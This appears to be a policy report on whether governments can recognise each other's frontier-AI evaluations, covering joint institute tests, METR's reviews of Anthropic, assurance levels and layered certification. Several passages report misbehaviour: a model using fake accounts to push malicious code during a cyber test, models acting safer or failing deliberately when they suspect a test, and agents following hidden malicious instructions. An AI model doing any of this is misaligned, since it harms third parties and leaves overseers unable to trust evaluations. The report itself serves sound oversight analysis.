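If an Illinois auditor, a federal verifier and the EU's AI Office all examine the same model, its developer will want them to accept each other's work. Mutual recognition assumes a second competent tester would get much the same result as the first. The Common Criteria countries rely on this assumption only for fairly shallow evaluations. For frontier models, the assumption holds fairly well when a test shows a model can do something dangerous, but much less well when it finds no danger.

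### Joint tests by government institutes

The best evidence on whether testers agree comes from a network of government AI institutes. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reports that in 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Britain's institute, UK AISI (2026), lists ten members, not including China: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

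An earlier joint exercise tested how well chat models follow safety rules in different languages (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third and largest exercise tested agents, and the network published the results in July 2025 (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). All members except the United States took part. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a full account.

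Half of the exercise concerned fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It compared two unnamed models, a large closed one (Model A) and a smaller one that anyone can download (Model B):

1. The institutes translated 156 English tasks, and the simulated software tools that went with them, into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.
2. Singapore's institute ran each task once per model and language. Some tasks asked for help with a crime. Others were harmless but hid a malicious instruction in a file, or invited a careless mistake such as posting a password.
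3. Staff at the institutes read the agent's steps and marked each task as a pass or a fail.
4. Two other models graded the same records, so that the institutes could compare automated grading with human grading.

Model A passed between 33 and 57 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and Model B between 14 and 35 per cent. Model A did better in every language, so all the institutes would have agreed that it was safer. They would have found it much harder to agree whether either model met a fixed pass mark.

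One reason for disagreement is chance. If a second institute had written 156 similar tasks of its own, its pass rate could easily have differed from the first institute's by ten percentage points. Grading was another reason. The better automated grader disagreed with the human verdict in 15 to 36 per cent of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41 per cent. The automated graders were usually more lenient than people, though not in Mandarin. People also disagreed with one another, for instance about whether an agent may send a doctor personal data without removing the patient's name.

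Even for the shared English results, Canada's institute reports a pass rate of 57.1 per cent for Model A and France's reports 60 per cent. The institutes may differ in whether they count tasks that nobody could grade, since 89 passes are 57.1 per cent of 156 tasks but 60 per cent of the 148 that remain if eight are excluded.

The pass rate alone could also mislead. On tasks about sensitive information, Model B scored 8 percentage points higher in Farsi than in English. Canada's institute read the records and found that the model often failed to finish the harmful task in Farsi because it was worse at operating the Farsi tools, not because it was more careful. An authority that had accepted the score without the records would have wrongly concluded that the model was safer in Farsi. The institute expects models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves.

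### How the test setup changes the result

The other half of the exercise tested hacking ability. The British, Australian and EU institutes ran two more models, E and F, on two sets of challenges and then changed one setting at a time. Most changes made little difference. For example, doubling the amount of text a model could process per task produced almost no extra successes. Two institutes with slightly different settings would therefore often get similar results, which supports mutual recognition of their tests.

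The choice of challenges affected scores most. Model E solved about 68 per cent of one set but 11 per cent of the other, which was written for professionals. When testers raised the setting that controls how varied a model's answers are, Model E's average score on the easier set fell by 39 per cent, while Model F's hardly changed. A standard value for this setting would therefore have affected the two models differently.

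Seah and colleagues found signs of a faulty test environment in 40 per cent of Model F's failed attempts and 13 per cent of Model E's. In one task, the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. Such faults make a model look less capable of hacking than it is, and in a safety test, underestimating a model's capability is more dangerous than overestimating it.

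Institutes also have to decide how to count repeated attempts. Model F solved 45 of the 79 easier challenges in some attempts but not in others. If a model solves a challenge 30 per cent of the time, an institute that reports the average records 30 per cent. An institute that counts any success in ten attempts has a 97 per cent chance of recording the challenge as solved. The second method better matches the situation of a criminal who can keep trying.

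A test setup can also suit one model better than another. A model might score 100 per cent on a hacking test with a setup adapted to it, but 70 per cent with the standard one. Both scores are correct, but the standard setup is fairer for comparing models, while the adapted one better measures what this model can do.

If a law required extra safeguards for models that score above 80 per cent on a test, two honest testers could reach opposite verdicts on the same model because they set up the test differently. The higher score is the relevant one for safety, because a skilled attacker would also adapt the setup. An authority can therefore accept another's finding that a model exceeded the limit, but before it accepts a finding that a model stayed below the limit, it needs to know how hard the tester tried to get a high score.

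### Models that suspect a test

A capable AI model may work out that it is being tested, whereas Volkswagen had to install software in its cars to recognise an emissions test. The institutes already saw signs of this in the joint exercise. One agent, told to create a fake identity and apply for a US social security number, did so and added a warning about using "such simulations responsibly". In English alone, the institutes counted at least two such cases for Model A and five for Model B.

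When a model suspects it is being tested, testers cannot tell whether it behaved well because it is safe or because it thought someone was watching. In a hypothetical example, a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of cases when it suspects nothing, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of 1,000 test cases, it misbehaves in about 4 of the other 40. The tester reports a rate of 0.4 per cent, but the rate in ordinary use could be 10 per cent, which is 25 times as high.

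The tester could look only at the 40 cases in which the model showed no suspicion. But even if the model misbehaved in none of them, the true rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A thousand such cases would lower that limit to 0.3 per cent. The tester would also have to assume that the model writes its suspicions down where others can read them.

If models can notice that a test is artificial, every certificate that depends on good behaviour in a test is weaker. A second institute's certificate doesn't fix this if its test is equally artificial, because the model will probably notice that too, and the two institutes will agree on a result that may be wrong.

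Anthropic and the UK AISI have already disagreed about how to interpret models' behaviour in tests. The institute had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with real internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic and the institute each investigated and published their findings in October. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they realised they were being tested.

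If training is the reason, the newer models are safer, but if awareness is the reason, the tests have become less informative and the models may be as dangerous as before. Repeating the same tests cannot settle which explanation is right. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its assessment the possibility that awareness is more common than the company believes.

This problem affects tests of ability less. A model that breaks into a well-defended network has shown that it can, whether or not it believed it was being tested. But a model that suspects it is being tested might fail deliberately, so a low score is again less reliable than a high one.

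### What a second assessor learns from more access

A second assessor can also examine the developer's evidence instead of repeating its tests. Anthropic's report, published in August 2026 with some passages removed, concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from models pursuing aims their developer did not intend (misalignment) was low as of July. METR, an independent evaluation group, then reviewed the internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

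Anyone relying on the verdict needs to know the reason for it, because good safeguards might also contain the next model, while limited ability stops being a reason as models improve. The report's internal version contained examples that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A foreign authority with only the public report would have had too much confidence in that monitoring.

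METR had far more access for its next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But the estimate from benchmark scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how METR analysed the data. A second team with the same data could therefore have reported almost no acceleration or nearly a tripling.

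In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then. Two assessors can therefore agree about the level of danger but disagree about whether a rule applies.

Preparing for an outside assessor can reveal problems. In July, Anthropic disclosed three cases of unauthorised access, which it had found by searching about 141,000 records of model activity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that, while collecting material for METR, staff found a set of records they had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then searched 481 million records and found no other case as serious. All four incidents happened in tests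 built by the same outside partner, in which a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. Auditors who use tests from the same supplier will share its mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

Before relying on METR's work, another authority would need to know what METR could see and what Anthropic could change. The terms varied a great deal within three months:

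| METR's subject in 2026 | What METR had | Anthropic's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, September | Ten business days of access for tests, 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview | It could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version |
| Misalignment, October | The internal risk report only | It could veto or redact the review, and redacted nothing |
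| Speed of AI research, November | Over eleven weeks of access to staff and internal data | It could redact non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |

The assessment with the deepest access is also the hardest for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

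A single assessor can also cover several companies. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This approach removes the need for assessors to recognise each other's work and makes the companies easier to compare, but any blind spot in METR's method affects the findings on all four.

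### Models change and tests wear out

Evaluations of frontier models can go out of date within months, whereas a kettle's certificate remains useful for as long as the factory makes the same kettle. METR published its evaluations of Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November. The October review of misalignment risk covered models that existed in July, and Anthropic already had a newer model when the review appeared. A country that waited for that review and then added its own review would have fallen further behind.

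METR dealt with this pace by assessing models incrementally. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic and its own knowledge of earlier models, and ran only a few tests itself. This is reasonable for a modest upgrade, as long as someone checks whether the upgrade is modest. The Dutch vehicle authority has to make the same check when Tesla changes its driving software.

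Tests can also become too easy. In June, METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model did so well that the tasks could not establish an upper limit on its abilities (METR, 2026). A second laboratory could repeat all 38 and get the same scores without learning how much more the model could do. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to rely partly on other evidence. Another authority would find that judgement harder to check than a score.

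The safeguards around a model can change as well. The UK institute tested Mythos 5 without the protections against cyber misuse that Anthropic builds into its generally available models. The results show what the model can do if those protections fail, but not how often an ordinary customer could misuse it. A certificate would have to name the model's version, safeguards and tools, and could go out of date if any of these changed.

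### Tests that depend on state secrets

Testing whether a model can help build a nuclear or biological weapon requires knowing which answers would work, and some of that knowledge is classified. Even the questions could reveal which steps a government considers hardest, so it cannot give them to every partner. Some partners would therefore receive a verdict without the questions, the model's answers or the marking scheme.

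Because there is so little to check, recognition depends on trust between governments. Close allies may trust each other enough, but an authority that has to justify its decision in court or to its parliament could hardly rely on a test that none of its staff has seen. The Common Criteria countries had a similar difficulty with products that protect state secrets.

Keeping tests secret helps safety because developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen. Two governments that write secret tests from their own knowledge may also miss different dangers, in which case the two tests together would catch more than either would alone. But neither government can find out how much the tests overlap without revealing its own.

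Two governments could get a rough idea of whether they can rely on each other's tests by running both tests on the same ten older models and comparing the rankings. If the rankings are almost the same, each government has some reason to trust the other's verdict on a new model. If the rankings differ, the tests measure different things, and running both is probably worthwhile.

### What evaluators can share

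Methods are the easiest to share. The network has published a list of key practices and open questions for automated evaluations, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. The joint exercise produced practical advice, such as trying settings on a few typical tasks first and checking that every task is solvable. The institutes also ran the exercise's harder hacking challenges with code from the US institute, although the United States did not take part.

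Joint work can also lead to better tests. The exercise showed that agents struggle to handle sensitive data even when nobody is trying to trick them. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) followed up with a joint evaluation of data leaks by agents doing routine work.

Sharing full logs of what a model did would avoid the most repeat testing. In some of the joint tasks, an agent began carrying out a criminal request and then paused to ask a question. Human graders failed it for partial compliance, while some automated graders passed it because the crime was incomplete. A country with the log can apply its own definition of failure without running the test again, just as a kettle certifier can compare a recorded temperature with a stricter national limit.

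Raw results for each task and attempt let others recalculate a score and find mistakes. The closing recommendations of the joint exercise identify Model F as the model that got worse with more randomness, but the detailed results show it was Model E. An authority that had received only the recommendations would have adjusted the settings for the wrong model.

A second institute could also repeat a random fifth of the attempts under the same settings, as with the repeat readings in Gujarat. This would cost a fraction of what a full evaluation costs. The developer would have to keep the tested version available so that both institutes test the same model.

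Some logs have to stay confidential because they contain working attack methods or trade secrets, but the assessor can at least list what is missing. METR's November assessment includes a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Other authorities can then see which conclusions depend on evidence they cannot check.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls for coordinated safety evaluations that produce comparable and reviewable evidence. It also assesses 24 countries and finds most weaker in technical evaluation and verification than in setting up institutions. A country with nobody qualified to read test logs will have to rely on another country's conclusions or borrow its experts.

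## Proposed layered schemes for frontier models

A country that relies on someone else's assessment of a frontier model needs to know how closely the assessors looked, whether their government supervises them properly, and whether they examined the model or only its developer. Three proposals each address one of these concerns. Assurance levels would show how deep an audit went, an international body could certify countries' oversight of AI, and certifiers could issue separate certificates for a developer's management and for its model. None of these is a complete layered scheme, but countries could combine them.

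### Four depths of audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At every level, an auditor checks the developer's safety claims and compares its practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. The levels differ in how much the auditor can see and how much it has to rely on what the developer says. The cost figures are rough estimates.

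| Level | Duration and cost | What auditors can see | What they can conclude | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Standard tests revealed no dangerous abilities or glaring gaps | Abilities that take skill to draw out, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
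| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's inner workings, samples of logs, incident records, staff in several departments | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, skilled fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, with authority to examine any system or decision | No large undisclosed training run took place | Collusion, tampering with monitoring or hardware |
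| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | The company complied, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Evasion methods that even expert designers do not know |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for all frontier AI and want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-year. They thought that, with enough investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. By these definitions, METR's ten days of access to Mythos 5.1 look like AAL-1 work. Its eleven weeks inside Anthropic had features of AAL-2, although that work concerned the pace of research more than the safety of a model.

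The levels fit a layered scheme fairly well. Countries could share AAL-1 as a baseline, and a country that wanted more could require AAL-2 as its national supplement. The AAL-2 auditor could reuse the test results from the AAL-1 audit, but would have to check the company statements that the first auditor had accepted.

The level of an audit indicates how much confidence to place in its findings, not how safe the company is. In an AAL-3 audit, auditors can conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor, so a certificate has to state both the level and the finding.

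Auditors can also reach a correct conclusion about the wrong system or the wrong use of it. A company's public chatbot may be well protected while its own staff use a more powerful version with fewer restrictions. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm as an agent that carries out a long series of steps. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to assess the whole company, including models it uses only internally. AAL-1 covers one system, so it mostly cannot do this.

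Nearly 50 people contributed to the proposal, including staff of METR, the evaluation group Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions, though not all of them endorse every part of it. Some of their employers could gain work if governments made audits compulsory.

The proposal's main weakness is that its baseline, AAL-1, would probably miss the kind of omission that defeated earlier audits, because AAL-1 auditors accept most company statements. PIP hid its unapproved gel, and Microsoft's security plan left out its engineers in China. AAL-1 also has the lightest independence rules, so the auditors who rely most on a company's word would have the fewest safeguards against wanting to please it. AAL-2 requires a waiting period for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and AAL-3 requires the money to come from someone other than the audited company.

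Brundage and colleagues accept that letting companies choose their auditors has caused repeated problems elsewhere, and want progress on other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026. They also propose an accreditation programme and a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the US body that supervises financial auditors. AAL-1 would still be better than self-assessment alone, but it offers little protection against a dishonest developer.

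### Certifying countries instead of companies

Even a good auditor achieves little if no government acts on the findings. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify whole countries. It would work as follows:

1. The organisation develops minimum standards with national regulators and companies.
2. Each country writes the standards into law and supervises its own developers. It could, for example, license frontier models, the firms that train them and large data centres.
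3. The organisation checks whether the country has the required laws and can reliably enforce them, and then certifies it.
4. Certified countries ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to export advanced chips to them.

Aviation works in a similar way. A UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), audits how well each country supervises its airlines and airports. The US aviation regulator can ban a country's airlines if that country's supervision falls short. Many countries treat ICAO's standards as a baseline and add safety requirements for aircraft arriving from abroad.

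Countries would join mainly for access to markets. In a hypothetical example, a country exports $10 billion worth of products containing AI each year, and meeting the standards would cost it $1 billion. If certified countries buy half of those exports, staying out puts $5 billion at risk, which is a strong reason to join. If they buy only 5 per cent, staying out risks $500 million, and the country may prefer not to join. The scheme therefore needs some large markets from the start.

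Smaller countries would have a further reason to join, because the organisation could monitor companies for governments that lack the staff. Countries with leading developers could leave inspections to their own regulators, which would help protect trade secrets.

Trager and colleagues also suggest certifying only countries that write the trade restrictions into their own law. Governments usually need political will to punish another country. Under this rule, a government that wanted to avoid punishing one would have to change its law, and could lose its own certificate. But if one major market left the scheme anyway, others might drop the restrictions too.

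However, customs officers would struggle to enforce an import ban, because a car part looks the same whichever AI model helped design it. An aircraft from an uncertified country is easier to detect because it has to land at an airport. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods.

The countries would also have to agree on what the standards cover. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that almost all of these governments address the same four functions in similar terms but differ on nearly everything else. Of the 17 that define general-purpose AI, only the EU and South Korea also set a numerical threshold. The rules could therefore cover a model in one country but not in another.

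A threshold can also become outdated quickly. In 2023, Trager and colleagues gave 10²⁴ operations as an example threshold for requiring a licence. That is a tenth of the EU's current threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of the one in the American state laws.

### The United States and China

The organisation would have most difficulty with the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. If it withdrew certification from either, every other member would have to stop importing products that contain that country's AI. Many governments would hesitate to impose that on their own businesses, so the organisation would be under pressure to certify both countries whatever their regulators did. Smaller countries could then demand the same leniency.

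The two countries' interests also differ more on AI than on aviation or nuclear power, where the great powers all want to prevent accidents and the spread of weapons. Each may fear that the other would use monitoring to learn its companies' secrets. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving seats on the governing board for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. They also expect some countries to keep separate monitoring programmes for matters they will not discuss with rivals.

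NIPP (2026), an American security think tank, objects to shared rules on other grounds. It notes that China called for international cooperation on AI regulation in 2025, but argues that regulation would restrain the United States more than China, because China has often accepted the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to avoid enforcement. A certificate based mainly on a country's written laws would do little to answer this objection. The organisation would need evidence of what companies actually do, and AAL-4, which could provide it, does not exist yet. Brundage and colleagues mention checking an agreement between the United States and China as a possible use of AAL-4.

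Qiao and colleagues, whose report the World Internet Conference convened in China, recommend a more gradual approach. Countries would first exchange methods and evaluate models jointly, and later explore mutual recognition of results. Their proposals contain no import ban and leave room for different systems of government. They find that fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries they assessed have fairly stable arrangements for recognising certificates, settling disputes and enforcing decisions across borders. Neither NIPP nor Qiao and colleagues speak for a government, so their views are only a rough guide to what Washington or Beijing would accept.

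A smaller group of aligned countries could begin with only one of the two powers, or with neither. Its members would trust one another more, could agree faster, and could later keep stricter rules on top of a global baseline. But outsiders would have less reason to regard the standards as legitimate, and a dangerous model could still come from a country outside the group.

### One certificate for the company and one for the model

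ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the first international standard for how an organisation manages AI. A certifier checks, among other things, whether the company has assessed its AI risks, assigned responsibility for them and reviewed how well its procedures work. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) describes the certificate as voluntary and typically valid for three years, with annual audits. A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifiers (ISO, 2025).

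Faveri and colleagues want standards bodies to build on this with joint certification, in which assessors would examine both a company's management system and its product and issue a certificate for each. Countries would share a narrow set of standards and add their own priorities when implementing them. Faveri and colleagues compare this to the internet's basic protocols, which connect very different networks by prescribing only what they need to have in common.

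The management half already exists. Anthropic received an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025 from Schellman, a firm run by Desai and accredited by an American body. *LAAF* (2026) describes the evidence on adoption as thin, because accredited certification began only in 2024 and 2025. Accreditors already duplicate some of each other's work. BSI (2026), the British certification company, not the German agency with the same initials, announced that it holds American, British and Dutch accreditation for this one standard. One accreditation would be enough if countries fully recognised each other's.

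According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the certificate attests to a documented and audited process, not that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. A certifier can confirm that a company has a procedure for testing whether its models help with cyberattacks, that a named manager approves the results and that the records are complete. But the certifier does not rerun the test, so it may not notice that the test was too easy or that the model recognised it as a test. The standard also leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to laws, contracts and circumstances, so two certified companies could accept very different levels of danger.

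In July 2026, about 18 months after Anthropic received its certificate, the company disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests. The certificate never covered how a particular model behaves, so the disclosure does not show that Schellman made a mistake. But customers who took the certificate as evidence about the models would have misunderstood it.

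The certificate also has limited legal value in Europe. ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard, so certification does not create a presumption that a company complies with the AI Act. European standards bodies are adapting some ISO texts to serve as harmonised standards, and a company that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 should have done much of the work.

Product assessments need different methods. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer that assessors use to examine an AI system's technical properties step by step. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) proposes a method for AI that controls physical equipment. The method leaves the verdict on the management system unchanged and adds a separate diagnosis of the system's security.

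For frontier models, the product half of joint certification is still mostly an idea. Brundage and colleagues find that no generally accepted audit criteria are detailed enough for such systems. Until such criteria exist, a company can obtain the easier management certificate and advertise it to customers who may not know that the product certificate is missing.

### One model in three markets

In a hypothetical example, a developer wants to offer one model in countries A, B and C. The countries jointly appoint an assessor for a shared baseline, and each adds a supplement on something the baseline leaves out. Any of the three countries can refuse the model.

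| Layer | What assessors test | Assessor-days | If the developer retrains the model | If it changes only a safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Dangerous abilities, with safeguards off | 20 | Lapses | Stands |
| Baseline | Whether the safeguards withstand misuse | 15 | Lapses | Lapses |
| Baseline | Protection of the model against theft | 10 | Stands | Stands |
| Baseline | How the company decides on releases and handles incidents | 15 | Stands | Stands |
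| A's supplement | The safeguards in A's two official languages | 15 | Lapses | Lapses |
| B's supplement | Whether the company can report incidents to B within 24 hours | 10 | Stands | Stands |
| C's supplement | Attacks on the software that controls C's power grid, with safeguards off | 25 | Lapses | Stands |

The baseline assessment takes 60 days and the three national supplements take 15, 10 and 25, for a total of 110. Without a shared baseline, the countries would each run a full assessment, taking 75, 70 and 85 days, or 230 in total. The layered scheme saves 120 days because assessors complete the baseline once instead of three times.

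The layered scheme would save $600,000 at $5,000 per assessor-day, a rate that matches the low estimate for an AAL-1 audit if the audit takes 60 days. The developer would hardly notice that amount. The saving in assessors' time matters more, because few people can do this work. Three separate assessments of one model would take 230 days, and in that time the same people could assess two models under the layered scheme and have ten days left.

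A management-system certificate could supply part of the evidence for the fourth row of the table, but it would not cover dangerous abilities, A's languages or C's power grid.

### What an update cancels

Suppose the developer retrains the model to make it better at operating other software. The model may now be able to carry out new attacks, and its safeguards may behave differently. The baseline results on abilities and safeguards therefore lapse, as do the supplements of A and C. Repeating these tests takes 75 days. The results on theft remain valid if the developer keeps the new version on the same protected computers, and those on company procedures remain valid until the next regular visit.

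If the developer changes only a safety filter, the safeguard tests in the baseline and in A lapse and must be repeated, which takes 30 days of work in total. C's result remains valid because its assessors tested the model with the filters off.

With separate national assessments, the retrained model would need 145 days of tests and the new filter would need 60. The saving grows with each update. If the developer retrains the model four times in a year, the layered scheme needs 300 days of tests for the updates, while three separate national schemes would need 580. Even the 300 days are nearly three times as many as the first assessment needs.

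Someone has to decide which kind of update has taken place, because a developer that passes off retraining as a filter change avoids 45 days of tests. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the conditions on which it depends, such as the model version and safety settings, and to be downgraded automatically if one of them changes materially. They would review company governance once or twice a year, examine new releases as they happen, and monitor the fastest-changing parts continuously. But they note that experts have not agreed on how large a change must be to require a new assessment. Qiao and colleagues recommend a review after every major version update, which leaves the same question open.

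### Changing one rule at a time

**The developer picks the baseline assessor.** Suppose the assessor the countries would appoint finds 70 of every 100 serious faults the baseline is meant to catch, and the most lenient one available finds 40. A developer that wants an easy assessment picks the lenient one, which doubles the missed faults from 30 to 60. The supplements cannot make up for this because they cover languages, incident reports and the power grid. All three countries rely on the same weak evidence, whereas with separate assessments a lenient assessor in A would not affect B or C.

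Some of the repeated work in the 120 days saved would therefore have been useful, because it would have exposed a bad assessor. The countries can restore much of that protection by having a second team repeat a random fifth of the baseline. This adds 12 days, for a total of 122, which is still little more than half of the 230 days needed without a common baseline. Licensing the assessors, as the FRONTIER Act would do with its verifiers, may exclude the worst ones but still lets the developer choose the most lenient of the rest.

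**A supplement repeats the baseline.** Suppose C drops its power grid tests and spends the 25 days repeating parts of the baseline. The total is still 110 days, and the developer pays the same. But nobody finds out before the model goes on sale whether it can take over the grid's control software. Repeating the tests could still reveal a careless baseline assessor, but the 12-day check would do that for less.

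The IEC, which runs the certification scheme for kettles, forbids countries from duplicating each other's tests, according to Trager and colleagues. A similar rule for AI would need an exception for random checks, or it would prevent countries from catching a dishonest assessor.

**A country may not refuse a certificate.** In tests by C's assessors, the model breaks into a copy of the grid's control system in 6 of 20 attempts. If C has to admit the model anyway, its 25 days produce only a warning, and the developer has little reason to fix the problem before launch. If C can refuse, the developer may well fix it in the version it sells everywhere, as Tesla did with its speed margin.

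The right to refuse also limits the damage from a lenient baseline assessor. Under MDSAP, for example, no regulator has to accept the auditor's conclusion about a medical device company. Aviation leaves similar decisions to each country. In 2015, after a passenger jet from Sharm el-Sheikh in Egypt crashed, Britain stopped all flights to and from the airport without having to wait for ICAO to act.

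C could also misuse this right, for instance by refusing a foreign model to protect a domestic developer. The three countries could reduce this risk by letting C refuse a model only based on tests it had announced in advance, and by requiring C to give A and B the full logs. If the logs showed a real danger, A and B would also have a reason to act.
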